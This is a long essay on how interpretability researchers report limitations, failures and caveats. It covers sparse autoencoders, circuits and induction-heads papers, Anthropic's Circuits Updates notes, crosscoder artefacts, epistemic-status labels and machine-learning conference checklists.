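Another commenter, who had helped develop an application of autoencoders, conceded that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's features should be disappointed. But the commenter expected much of interpretability's value to come from cases where nobody can collect the labelled examples that a linear probe needs. In one experiment, a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies relied on their gender. The researchers used autoencoder features to remove this reliance without any examples that separated gender from profession. The commenter admitted that deleting certain words also worked well on this task. In a further reply, a commenter doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, because researchers could put the effort into collecting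 the data instead. Nobody in the exchange pointed to a realistic task on which autoencoders clearly beat a strong simple method.

### The failures nobody prints

The main weakness of this convention is that authors choose which failures to publish. Readers don't know what a paper left out, even when a long list of limitations makes it look candid.

Suppose researchers try autoencoders on 100 tasks, and the autoencoders help on 10. If the researchers publish all 10 successes and 2 of the 90 failures, the method appears to work on 10 of 12 tasks, or 83%. If they publish 30 of the failures, the apparent success rate falls to 25%, which is still well above the true 10%. In both cases readers see some negative results, but they can't work out the true rate without knowing how many tasks the researchers tried.

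Published negative results on sparse autoencoders seem to have become more common. In early 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* remarked that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on practical tasks. A year later, Korznikov and colleagues wrote of a growing number. Researchers may have run more tests in between, or they may have become more willing to publish the failures they already had, and the number of published failures can't show which.

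In a blog post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels called their new results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months before. Promising results for autoencoders had repeatedly misled them. Each time, the advantage disappeared when they worked hard to find a strong simple method to compare against, so a team that stopped after the first comparison would have published a success in good faith. They wrote that they had wanted autoencoders to win and only later came to see a rigorous negative result as a contribution.

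Negative results can also appear outside papers, where fewer people look for them. An earlier progress update from Google DeepMind, for example, included some among material that hadn't met the team's bar for a paper.

Several practices would help reveal the unreported share. Researchers could state how many things they tried, as Lindsey and colleagues did with their figure of a quarter. They could choose examples at random before looking at the results, and publish all of them. The circuit-tracing team did this on a small scale by displaying 50 randomly sampled features from various layers alongside those picked for its case studies. Researchers could also register planned experiments in advance, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, so that outsiders can look for the ones that never led to a paper. This would be hard to apply to exploratory work, where researchers often don't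 know what they will try a few hours later, but it would suit comparisons like DeepMind's, in which the task and the rival methods are clear from the start.

Outsiders with the tools can also measure a failure rate themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software that draws the graphs for popular open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, later published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic and four other organisations. Somebody could now draw several hundred prompts at random, have people who didn't build the method judge each graph, and report how often the graphs explained the model's answer. This would give a success rate for those open models, but it wouldn't check the figure of a quarter for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic hasn't released that model's weights.

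## Margin notes, glossaries, change logs and printed comments

In circuits-style papers, acknowledged limitations often appear outside the main text, in a margin note, a glossary, a change log or a printed comment by another researcher. This keeps the main text short, but people who read only the main text will miss them.

### What margin notes are for

A margin note is a footnote that appears next to its sentence, or opens when the reader points at a marker. Many notes only define a term, credit a source or add an aside, and readers can skip these without misjudging the evidence. In *Zoom In*, one note defines "direction" where the paper claims that features correspond to directions. Another credits Tom McGrath of DeepMind with introducing the authors to Kuhn's work. A third explains that superposition might be possible because a layer with n neurons has room for only n exactly perpendicular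 directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

Readers can't safely skip notes that contain technical qualifications. For the curve circuit, Olah and colleagues show a single grid of weights between a crude curve neuron and a full one. They made the grid by multiplying the weights on either side of a small intermediate layer that the signal passes through. They acknowledge in a note that this "technically does ignore one ReLU non-linearity", the step at which intermediate neurons replace negative totals with zero.

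Suppose the crude neuron feeds an intermediate neuron with a weight of −2, which feeds the full curve neuron with a weight of −3. The product is +6, so the crude neuron appears to excite the full one. But if the crude neuron fires alone at strength 1, the intermediate neuron's total is −2, so it outputs zero and the full neuron receives nothing. The product gives the correct effect only while other inputs keep the intermediate neuron's total above zero.

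This qualifies the argument that researchers can read a curve-detecting procedure from the weights, but the arguments from photographs and drawings don't depend on the shortcut. A similar note qualifies the description of the dog-head circuit, adding that parts of heads also influence the later neurons by more direct routes than the two mirrored pathways.

### Are caveats in notes kept or hidden?

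The induction-heads paper has 31 notes. In one, Olsson and colleagues warn that their large models have only 14 or 15 saved snapshots, which makes the shape of the curves harder to judge than for small models. The note appears in a technical description of the models, long after the timing argument that depends on those curves, but it repeats a caveat the team had already given in the main text when assessing that argument.

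Another, more important note concerns the timing argument, which relies on many models changing at about the same point in training. According to the note, all these models saw the same tokens in the same order, except in the experiments that varied the dataset. Something about the text at that point could therefore have contributed to the coincidence. The experiments with a different dataset make this less likely, but they covered only small models. The main text mentions the shared order only much later, in a description of the training data.

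In the most surprising note, Olsson and colleagues report that removing attention heads other than induction heads from small models usually improved the in-context learning score. They suggest that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or from the context, so damaging the general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute. In an invented example, a model's loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, and removing a head raises these to 3.3 and 2.8. The model predicts worse at both positions, but its score improves from −0.4 to −0.5.

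If damaging a model can improve its score, that is a reason for caution about every argument that uses the score. The team could reasonably leave the ablation result out of its section on unexplained curiosities, because it had an explanation. Still, that section discusses whether the score is an artefact of its definition, and the result would have been useful there to readers with the same worry.

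The benefit of margin notes also depends on the format. On the web, a reader can read the snapshot caveat alongside the paragraph. The PDF version of the paper puts all 31 notes near the end, after the comments and the change log, so a reader has to look for the caveat there, as note 26.

There is little direct evidence on how readers use such notes, and nobody seems to have run an experiment on circuits-style papers. In a fairly simple one, researchers could give 100 people a version of the timing argument that mentions the shared order of the training data in a note, give another 100 a version that mentions it in the main text, and ask everyone for reasons to doubt the argument. If 30% of the first group and 50% of the second mentioned the shared order, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The study should also test how well people understood the argument, because moving every note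 into the text could clutter a paper so much that readers miss its main points.

Until someone does this, authors can at least imagine a reader who skips every note. If that reader would be too confident in a claim, the caveat belongs in the main text.

### Glossaries

*Zoom In* has a glossary with 13 entries. Some just explain jargon, such as "downstream" for "in a later layer". Others help outsiders check claims. A network has weights between neurons, but a circuit may connect directions, and the entry for "circuit" gives a formula for the weight between them. Anyone with the network can repeat the calculation and should get the same number. For example, if a direction is 0.6 times neuron A plus 0.8 times neuron B, and A and B feed a later neuron with weights of 1 and −0.5, the weight from the direction to that neuron is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5), or 0.2.

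The entry for "polysemantic feature" is harder to apply. Olah and colleagues exclude the dog-head neuron because they consider heads at different angles to be cases of one feature. But they don't explain how to decide whether things are unrelated, and Cammarata's later argument about the fox-and-car neuron depends on this. The glossary can't settle the dispute, but it helps readers see what it is about.

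Two papers can also confuse readers by defining the same term clearly but differently. Anthropic's researchers introduced induction heads in 2021 by describing a mechanism in a two-layer model, whereas the 2022 paper defined them by behaviour alone. In *some common confusion about induction heads*, a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports meeting many people who wrongly thought that someone had worked out the mechanism in larger language models.

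This evidence comes from conversations, not a survey. But the problem wasn't a missing definition, because Olsson and colleagues had explained their new definition in an opening section on key concepts and admitted that they had been a bit vague before. Separate names for the mechanism and the behaviour might have worked better. Neel Nanda's glossary of the field calls the mechanism an "induction circuit" and keeps "induction head" for the behaviour.

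### Change logs

A change log lists what authors altered after publication. It is especially useful for papers on a company's own website, where the text can change without any notice from a journal. (For *Zoom In*, readers can report mistakes on GitHub, a site for sharing code and tracking changes to it.)

The induction-heads paper's change log has one entry, dated 20 September 2022, about six months after publication. It adds that the team's test for copying counts only tokens that a head makes more likely. It also corrects the definition of prefix matching, the attention pattern that helps to identify an induction head, but the correction seems to have made the definition wrong.

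If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head attends from the second "Mrs" back to "Dursley". In the original definition, the head attends to "tokens that were preceded by the current token", which fits this example because "Mrs" comes before "Dursley". The change log lists this wording as incorrect. In the current appendix, the head attends to earlier tokens that come just before a match for the current token. Read literally, that means the word before the first "Mrs", which contradicts the paper's explanation of how induction heads work.

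The change log quotes the old wording, so readers can compare the two versions and work out what probably happened. They can't tell from the log whether the measurements ever used the wrong definition, but nothing in the entry suggests that any result changed.

A short change log also doesn't mean that few errors remain. The paper still places one of its example heads, which matches abstract patterns, at layer 8 of 40 in a table and at layer 26 in the text.

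### Printed comments and replications

Olsson and colleagues invited comments from several outside researchers who were also studying induction heads, and printed the responses in the paper. They credit the idea to the original Circuits thread and to Distill's discussion articles, an experiment in publishing other researchers' responses to a paper. Readers can see who checked the work and what they found, whereas many journals keep referees' reports private.

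Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that his group had reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models. To test the published description, the group replaced a head's attention with an idealised version that followed a simple rule, and measured how much of the head's contribution survived. Suppose a model's loss is 3.00 with the original head, 3.20 with the head removed, and 3.07 with the idealised version. The idealised version recovers 0.13 of the 0.20 increase in loss, or 65%.

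For the head that records the previous token, a rule of attending only to that token recovered 99% of the loss difference. The group's rule for the induction head was to attend to exact matches and to the first token of the text, where these heads often attend if there is no match. This recovered about 65%, and allowing for matches of two tokens in a row added another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution remained unexplained, even in a very simple model.

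The other comment came from Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam. He applied the paper's behavioural definition to the publicly available GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and found potential induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onwards. When he gave the largest GPT-2 the opening of *Harry Potter* with the first paragraph repeated, one head had virtually every token in the repeat attending to the token that had followed it in the original paragraph. He also put an interactive version online so readers could inspect every head. This was valuable because outsiders couldn't examine Anthropic's large models.

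Lieberum disagreed on a smaller point, the authors' speculation about how long a text must be for induction heads to form. He had seen induction develop with only four tokens of context in artificial data, and thought the required length depended more on the data than on the model. He wasn't sure the question was worth pursuing.

Invited comments like these can show that other researchers can reproduce a finding, including in other models. But neither comment tested the paper's main hypothesis about large models. Scherlis studied tiny models, and Lieberum showed that the heads exist in bigger ones but did not show how much they contribute.

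The authors also chose whom to ask for comments. Redwood's work was partly inspired by Anthropic's, and the authors thank Lieberum, among others, for detailed correspondence. These connections don't make the commenters' results wrong, and Scherlis's figures include an awkward gap. But readers can't tell from two printed comments whether other people declined the invitation, or whether anyone tried to find induction heads and failed.

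A short comment also leaves little room for a demanding test. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes one that Redwood researchers ran later. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, attends most where the two match best, and copies a "value" from there. In the standard picture of induction, the query and the value depend only on the tokens themselves, and the key depends only on the previous-token head's output. The researchers kept those inputs and replaced all the others to the induction heads with inputs from an unrelated text. This hurt performance, which it would not have done if the standard picture were complete.

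The experiment used a two-layer model and looked only at places in the text where induction was likely to help. Feeding the induction heads only unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, which confirms that the heads matter. Restoring the inputs specified by the standard account of induction recovered only 35% of that difference. Testing the parts separately recovered 90% for the value, 79% for the key and 51% for the query, so the account was weakest for the query.

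The researchers then added detail to the hypothesis. Allowing for the average attention of all the heads in the first layer brought the figure to 62%, and letting the query and key use the last three tokens brought it to 76%. They reached 91% by leaving several first-layer heads untouched, but that version of the hypothesis rules out less, so it is easier to satisfy. A more specific version recovered 86%.

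The 35% isn't directly comparable with the 65% in Scherlis's comment. His group had idealised where one head attends, while the later test also restricted the information the heads could use, and did so only on selected parts of the text. But it shows that the simple mechanism was a much less complete explanation than a reader of the 2022 paper might have assumed. Some of that paper's authors apparently hadn't assumed this, since their guesses were roughly right when the Redwood researchers described the test and asked them to predict the result.

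## Informal research notes

The last of the six conventions is the informal research note, a short published report that its authors ask readers not to treat as a finished paper. Unlike change logs and printed comments, which accompany finished papers, a note is for work that may never become one.

Suppose the team that studies neuron 212 spends an afternoon testing it and notices that it also fires at piano keyboards. In an informal research note, they would describe this in three paragraphs, mention that they tried only 40 pictures, and ask readers not to rely on the result yet. They would also record it in their laboratory notebook, which is private and keeps everything, including the mistakes. If they worked on it for three months and posted a complete paper before any journal had reviewed it, that would be a preprint, which they would present as finished. A workshop paper can be as short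 and tentative as a note, but reviewers have accepted it. A blog post could contain any of this, and readers often have to guess how carefully the team checked it. Many informal notes are technically blog posts, and differ from other posts only in explicitly asking readers not to rely on the result yet.

### Circuits Updates

Anthropic's interpretability team began *Circuits Updates*, a series of notes, in May 2023. In each issue, the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. It also explains that it expects to publish more on some items, while others are minor points it will probably never write a paper about.

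The May 2023 issue contained eight short notes, a digest of new comments on the team's papers, and a long review of other groups' work. In one note, the team announced that it would try to extract features from real models with dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. It hoped either to find superposition in real models or to become much more sceptical of the approach. Five months later, it published a paper on interpretable features found in a one-layer language model. Announcing a plan makes it a little harder to leave a failure unreported, though the team didn't specify what would count as a failure.

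The January 2024 issue described difficulties that few people would write a paper about. Before turning to language models, the team had tried dictionary learning on very small networks that recognise handwritten digits, expecting them to be easier, but they were harder. Many features matched a particular way of drawing a digit, but the team couldn't tell whether the network used these features or they were just clusters of similar images. Reconstructing the activations accurately required either about as many features as images or many active features per image. The team added that, as far as it knew, nobody had explained how even these simple networks work once they have a hidden layer.

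Other issues contain job advertisements and lists of open problems. The April 2024 issue has an essay by Tom Henighan on caloric, an imaginary fluid that physicists once used to explain heat. The theory was wrong but led to results that physicists still use, and Henighan hoped that the superposition hypothesis might be similarly useful even if someone disproved it.

The form has changed more than the wording. By early July 2026, Anthropic's feed listed 19 issues. The team has called the updates monthly, but it twice went about six months without publishing one. Named editors appear from at least August 2024, and several recent issues contain a single item. In the June 2026 issue, for example, Der, Kamath and Thompson average a model's activations over a whole turn of a conversation and train an autoencoder on the averages. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the averaged features were rated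 the better description of a turn 77% of the time. But when Sonnet had to pick the right turn out of ten from its features, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. The note links to a full paper with more experiments.

The request to imagine a lab meeting has stayed the same. The sentence before it changed slightly in 2025, when the August and September issues referred to "these monthly updates", but the older wording was back by May 2026. Anthropic (2024) also repeats the whole disclaimer on its main website, with a link to the August 2024 issue.

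The disclaimer is always the same, so it doesn't help readers tell an afternoon's idea from the summary of a full paper. Warnings inside the individual notes are more useful. When the team listed features from an eight-layer model in January 2024, it said it had moderate confidence in the labels, less than in its previous paper, and compared them to a biologist's field notes. It also warned that the features were far from a random sample, because the team had preferred ones that might matter for safety.

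### The tanh penalty

Researchers often train sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty, which keeps most features inactive by adding to the loss in proportion to each feature's activation. The penalty also makes strong features come out weaker than they should, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose the loss is the squared error plus 2 for each unit of activation. If a feature should have an activation of 10, an exact copy gives a loss of 20. An activation of 9 gives a loss of 19, with 1 from the error and 18 from the penalty, so the autoencoder learns to output 9.

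In the February 2024 issue, Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues described their attempt to use a tanh penalty to keep autoencoders from underestimating strong activations. The penalty rises like the L1 penalty for weak activations and then levels off, so raising an activation from 9 to 10 adds almost nothing to it.

The usual statistics improved, often by a wide margin. For a given number of active features, the language model lost less accuracy when the researchers replaced its activations with the autoencoder's copy. But the features themselves were much harder to interpret. Many more fired very often, in some cases over 10% of the time, and it is hard to think of a specific concept that appears in a tenth of all text.

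The researchers varied both penalty settings and made small changes to the autoencoder, but couldn't solve the problem or fully explain it. If features fired too often simply because the total pressure on them was too weak, a heavier penalty should have eliminated the most frequent ones, but it didn't. They put the idea aside. A team that had measured only the two statistics could have published the same experiment as a success.

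### Ghost grads

Jermyn and Templeton proposed ghost grads in January 2024 to revive dead features, which are autoencoder features that have stopped activating. A feature that never activates gets no training signal, so it usually stays dead. In very large autoencoders, more than half the features could be dead even if researchers used resampling, which gives dead features new starting weights. Ghost grads instead put the dead features through a separate calculation that always gives them a positive output, and train them to predict what the rest of the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

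Jermyn and Templeton reported that the new method worked "significantly better" than resampling and left very few dead features, often none. It also required roughly twice as much computation.

A month later, Tom Conerly reported a bug in the team's code, which had treated every feature as dead at the start of training and so applied ghost grads to all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Conerly also lowered the team's stated confidence in ghost grads, which had been a big improvement for one-layer models but made little difference for larger ones in early experiments. The team didn't understand well when or why they helped.

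In March, the team wrote that several of its earlier training tricks no longer gave meaningful improvements, because it had fixed bugs and made other changes. It added notices to the January and February notes to tell readers that its views on ghost grads had changed. The recipe it published in April used neither ghost grads nor resampling, because fewer than 1% of features were now dead at the end of training.

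The team dropped the method about three months after proposing it, which is less time than many journals take to review a paper. By then, an open-source library for training autoencoders had added support for ghost grads, and outside researchers who replicated the method had found that it did worse than resampling. Anthropic's team stopped using it because the features in its autoencoders had mostly stopped dying, not because the team had shown that the method doesn't work. Anthropic later noted that Gao and colleagues had used a variant to prevent dead features in their autoencoders, so the idea may still be useful in some setups.

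### The January 2025 recipe

The January 2025 issue describes a newer recipe for training autoencoders. The team offered it as a starting point for outside groups and warned that it hadn't tested every choice separately. The recipe prevents dead features in another way, with a small penalty on features that don't fire. The team also brought back a tanh penalty, without mentioning that it had found tanh features hard to interpret eleven months earlier. Other changes to the recipe, such as setting activations below a learned threshold to zero, may have solved that problem. But anyone who gave up on tanh after reading the 2024 note would have to guess why the team returned to it.

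The page also gave the wrong range for some of the autoencoder's random starting weights. It gave −1/n to 1/n, where n is the number of activations the autoencoder takes in, but the correct range is −1/√n to 1/√n. For n = 4,096, anyone who followed the page would have started with weights 64 times too small (within about ±0.00024 instead of ±0.016). Training can often make up for a poor start, so the mistake may not have mattered much, but nobody seems to have checked.

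The team put a correction at the top of the page that quotes both formulas, so people can compare them with their own code. The correction has no date, so if another group writes that it followed the January 2025 recipe, readers can't tell which formula it used. The page also still recommends two values for the strength of the sparsity penalty, "around 10" in one paragraph and 20 in a later one. Small slips like these matter more in a recipe than in most notes, because people copy the numbers.

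### Crosscoders

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (October 2024), Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced a variant of the sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features for several layers, or even several models. They called the work a preliminary note and warned that it was "not at the level of quality or rigor" of their full papers. In an 18-layer model, a single crosscoder described the whole model's activity much more concisely than 18 separate autoencoders did. The note also reported early experiments with cross-layer transcoders, the design Anthropic later used for the stand-in models in its circuit-tracing papers.

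Other researchers were especially interested in model diffing, which means finding out what fine-tuning changed inside a model, for instance when it turned a base model that only continues text into a chatbot. For each feature, the crosscoder learns one activation shared by both models and a separate direction for each model. If the base model's direction has a length of zero, the feature plays no part in reconstructing that model's activations, so it looks like something the model learned during fine-tuning.

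Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they compared the lengths of each feature's decoder vectors for the two models, they found "three obvious groups": features shared by both models, those only in the base model, and those only in the fine-tuned model. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features. The researchers admitted that they had cherry-picked their examples and that most of the exclusive features were not immediately interpretable.

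Two days after the note appeared, other researchers released an open-source crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and a replication of the main results. Anthropic's team kept working on the uninterpretable features. In February 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported in a further note, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and to have several unrelated meanings.

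Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) then showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many of these features probably weren't exclusive. They traced the problem to the crosscoder's L1 penalty, which grows with the length of each direction and can mislead researchers in two ways.

One is an extreme form of shrinkage. Suppose a feature with an activation of 1 should have a length of 3 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model. With the penalty from the earlier example, the loss is lowest at lengths of 2 and 0. The feature now looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it too.

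The other problem is that a crosscoder can split a shared concept in two. A single feature with a length of 1 in both models adds 2 to the penalty when it is active. Two separate features, one for the base model and one for the chat model, each with a length of 1, also add a total of 2, so the penalty doesn't favor the single shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

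To detect these cases, they took each feature that seemed exclusive to the chat model and measured how well its direction explained the base model's activations. A truly exclusive feature should have explained almost nothing. They tested 3,176 such features in a crosscoder they had trained on Gemma 2 2B with the original penalty, and most failed. They concluded that the three clean groups were an artefact of the penalty. They couldn't examine the Claude crosscoder, but it used the same kind of penalty and may well have had the same problem.

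Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text and doesn't penalise length. Most of its chat-only features passed the test. In a further experiment, they added features from each crosscoder to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how closely the predictions matched the chat model's own. They ranked the features by how exclusive their lengths made them seem. With BatchTopK, the top half of the features removed 50% of the difference over the first few words of an answer, and the bottom half removed 6%. With the original penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse.

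The original crosscoder captured much of what changed in fine-tuning, but the lengths were a poor guide to which features were responsible. When Minder and colleagues added all the features at once, the original and improved versions performed almost identically, removing 78% of the difference over the first few words and 59% over whole answers. The researchers tested only the middle layers of small models, though, and even the improved version can't distinguish a concept the model learned in fine-tuning from an old one it now uses in new situations.

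Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues had acknowledged that most of the exclusive features were hard to interpret. Minder and colleagues cited this as a reason to suspect a problem, and later found that the features most affected by the artefacts were also the least interpretable.

### How later work cites the notes

Only people who read a web page see the disclaimer at the top. Many others learn about a result from a later paper, where "Lindsey et al., 2024" looks the same whether it refers to a note or to a finished article.

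Minder and colleagues introduce the crosscoder as "a novel and scalable tool" and don't mention that its inventors had called the work preliminary. The post that released the open-source crosscoder calls the inventors' note a "mini-paper" in its text and a "paper" in its title. A later study of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, describes crosscoders in one sentence as an extension of sparse autoencoders and doesn't discuss where the idea came from. A blog post on sparsity penalties comes closest to presenting its source as an informal note, since it describes the tanh penalty as something that Anthropic "recently discussed in their updates".

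None of these four examples repeats the request to treat the results like remarks at a lab meeting, though four is a small sample and a proper survey might find more careful ones. The omission did little harm in Minder and colleagues' work, because they tested the method much more thoroughly than the disclaimer would have required.

The study of mixture-of-experts models also used the BatchTopK version of the crosscoder. The improvement had reached at least some of the people who needed it, even though the warning about the original method had disappeared. This makes sense because researchers who want to use a method look for the best current version and have no similar reason to look up the original warning.

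### Fast reports and early adoption

Notes are most clearly useful for reporting small failures. The tanh result took a few paragraphs to report and may have saved other teams weeks of work. A paper on it would have taken much longer to write and might have been hard to publish. Notes can also let researchers develop an idea slowly. In May 2023, Chris Olah sketched how superposition might affect the connections between features as well as the features themselves, and called the sketch preliminary thinking. Two years later, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the problem in toy models in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* and said they now considered it central to understanding whole networks. The team has since moved on to a real language model in Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

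Crosscoders spread much faster, and the paper that exposed the artefact came about six months after the note. Publishing early gave outsiders a chance to find the mistake. Anthropic's team might have found it themselves if they had held the work back until it met the standard of a full paper, since the test that Minder and colleagues used is a fairly simple calculation. But they might also have missed it, and readers would then have trusted the three groups more.

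The harm from early adoption depends on what people use a method for. Somebody who adopted ghost grads too soon mostly wasted computing time. A false result from model diffing could do more harm. Suppose an auditor finds a feature for deceiving users that seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model, and the developer changes the fine-tuning data in response. If the base model already had the feature, the developer has changed the wrong thing.

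A general disclaimer doesn't help readers much, because it applies equally to every sentence in a note. The crosscoder note included specific warnings about its examples and the uninterpretable features, but not about the finding that failed, the three groups, which it called remarkable and obvious. It could have added that its authors hadn't checked whether the exclusive features were really absent from the other model. Readers would then have known which experiment to run before relying on the method, and the warning would have been short enough for other researchers to repeat when citing the note.

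## Where the conventions came from and who took them up

Almost none of the six conventions began with the circuits papers. Doctors, bloggers and scientists in other fields had used most of them for years, and some machine-learning researchers had been urging their colleagues to do the same. For each convention, the table gives an early example (not necessarily the first), what the circuits researchers changed, and a later example.

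| Convention | Early example | What the circuits researchers changed | Later example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered claims | Schwann's three claims about cells (1839) | Made openly speculative claims about neural networks in general | Gurnee and colleagues' test of universality |
| Arguments listed one by one | Thomas Aquinas's five arguments for God's existence (13th century) | Based each argument on a different kind of observation | Olsson and colleagues' six arguments |
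| Stated confidence | Grades of evidence in clinical guidelines (1990s) | Graded each argument separately and named the kind of evidence | Yin and Steinhardt's labels for findings and conjectures |
| Open questions, limits and negative results | Lists of open questions in charity reviews (by 2017) | Published prompts on which a method fails, with a rough success rate | Google DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders |
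| Margin notes, glossaries, change logs and printed comments | Distill's discussion articles | Printed outsiders' replications inside the paper | Nanda's glossary of the field |
| Informal research notes | Posts on research forums | Started a regular series with a standing disclaimer | Google DeepMind's progress updates |

Some later examples are much more closely connected to the circuits papers than others. Gurnee and colleagues set out to test a claim from *Zoom In*, whereas Yin and Steinhardt's way of marking conjectures only resembles the grades in the induction-heads paper. The clearest acknowledgements come from Olah's own circle, where both the Transformer Circuits Thread and the induction-heads paper credit Distill.

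### Complaints before 2020

Two years before *Zoom In*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that many papers presented speculation as explanation. Their main example was batch normalization, a popular technique for training neural networks. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of a network's activations during training. They never specified how to measure those changes, yet another paper repeated the explanation as "well-known". Later work suggested that the explanation may be wrong.

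Lipton and Steinhardt also criticised themselves. Steinhardt had once written that having many irrelevant features gives an attacker more room to fool a system, but he had run no experiment to measure this. He recalled being reluctant to label a core part of his argument speculative.

They praised two earlier papers for handling speculation better. The paper that introduced dropout, which trains a network with randomly chosen neurons switched off, compared it at length to sexual reproduction but kept the comparison in a section called "Motivation". In a 2012 guide to training neural networks, Yoshua Bengio told readers that they should challenge his recommendations and that researchers often hadn't formally validated them.

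Lipton and Steinhardt wanted authors to say which problems remained open, because researchers may neglect a question they wrongly believe is solved. They also asked reviewers to prefer a paper with one simple idea and two negative results to one that gets the same improvement by combining three ideas without testing them separately.

These complaints weren't new in 2018 either. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that Drew McDermott had criticised AI researchers in 1976 for failing to separate speculation from technical claims. In 1988 Paul Cohen and Adele Howe wanted researchers to ask when their systems wouldn't work. People kept repeating such complaints because few researchers acted on them, so the circuits researchers contributed mostly by putting the advice into practice.

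Steinhardt is also the second author of the 2025 paper that marks its findings as shown or conjectured. He had been asking for that distinction since 2018, so he didn't need to learn it from Anthropic.

### Epistemic status and reasoning transparency

On LessWrong, a forum that overlaps heavily with the AI safety community, many posts open with an "epistemic status", a line about how confident the author is or how much work went into the post. The practice goes back at least to *Epistemic State* (muflax, 2011), which explained the labels on the pages of a personal website. muflax had changed their mind about some old texts and didn't want to delete them, but worried that readers would take them for current views. These labels therefore served more to record whether the author still believed a page than to grade its evidence.

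Another blogger, Gwern, borrowed the idea and added a scale of probability words adapted from American intelligence reports. Scott Alexander, whose blog many LessWrong users read, replaced the scale with free text. A commenter traced this history in 2018, after Raemon's *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status* proposed that LessWrong give authors a short menu of labels: "exploratory", "my best guess" and "authoritative".

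The commenter liked the menu because authors had been using free-text labels to show off their wit, when the labels should have helped readers compare posts. Another user objected that a menu loses nuance, like a multiple-choice test in which every option is slightly wrong. The commenter replied that this loss affects the writer and that the menu gives readers a fixed point of comparison.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" later used a similar set of grades for its claims but didn't define them, so readers couldn't use them to compare its claims with another paper's.

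A label can also make authors less careful. In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, a blogger admits to adopting the labels as "a hack" for publishing half-baked ideas, but still considers them honest and useful. The labels tell readers which ideas are half-baked, but they can also lead authors to publish more of them.

A more demanding version came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Muehlhauser (2017) called it "reasoning transparency" and wanted writers to help readers decide how far to change their minds. He recommended that writers open with a summary of the main conclusions, identify the most important considerations, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

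Muehlhauser listed many kinds of support for a claim, from careful examination of studies the writer feels qualified to assess down to a vague impression. A few words are sometimes enough to indicate the kind of support, as when he wrote in a report on insomnia that one way of measuring sleep "supposedly (I haven't checked)" agrees well with a better one. When a claim mattered more, he gave a number. He thought his list of about 70 systematic reviews was fairly complete, and added in a footnote that he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five that met certain criteria, an estimate that a more thorough search could test.

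His extreme example was a review of the Against Malaria Foundation by the charity evaluator GiveWell, which had 125 endnotes and a list of open questions. He thought this level of detail would take most writers more effort than it was worth.

The two-part grades in the induction-heads paper closely resemble this, but the resemblance isn't evidence of borrowing, and Olsson and colleagues credited the structure of their arguments to Amodei. The second part of each 2022 grade describes the experiment, whereas Muehlhauser's categories describe what the writer did to check a claim. So a reader of the induction-heads paper learns that the evidence for large models is correlational, but not whether anyone rechecked the analysis.

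### Conference rules

Machine-learning conferences began to require some of the same habits at about the same time. A year after *Zoom In*, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) announced a form that everyone submitting a full paper to NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, would have to complete. Authors had to answer the question "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" and say whether they had included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce their main results.

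Authors could answer "no" to questions on the NeurIPS checklist without being rejected for it. Beygelzimer and colleagues also promised to tell reviewers to reward openness about limitations. The sources they named for their ideas included an earlier reproducibility checklist, standard forms for documenting datasets and models, and another conference's ethics questions, but not Distill. The checklist is still mandatory, according to the 2026 NeurIPS handbook.

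Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, adopted a stricter rule. EMNLP, a conference in the field, required every paper submitted in 2022 to have a section titled "Limitations" and said it would reject papers without one, without sending them to review. The section didn't count towards the page limit.

ACL's *Main Conference* (2022), the call for papers for the field's main conference in 2023, did the same. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for several of these conferences, still rejects papers without the section. The field's own checklist also covers topics such as data collection and computing resources. Only reviewers used to see the answers, but ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that accepted papers would now include them.

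These rules apply to thousands of papers by people who may never have heard of Distill. But it is easier to check that a section exists than that it is useful. The team that studied neuron 212 could satisfy EMNLP's requirement by writing "We examined only one network" under the right heading, without mentioning the picture of fog. Anthropic's circuit-tracing team printed the prompts on which its method failed, though no such rule required it to.

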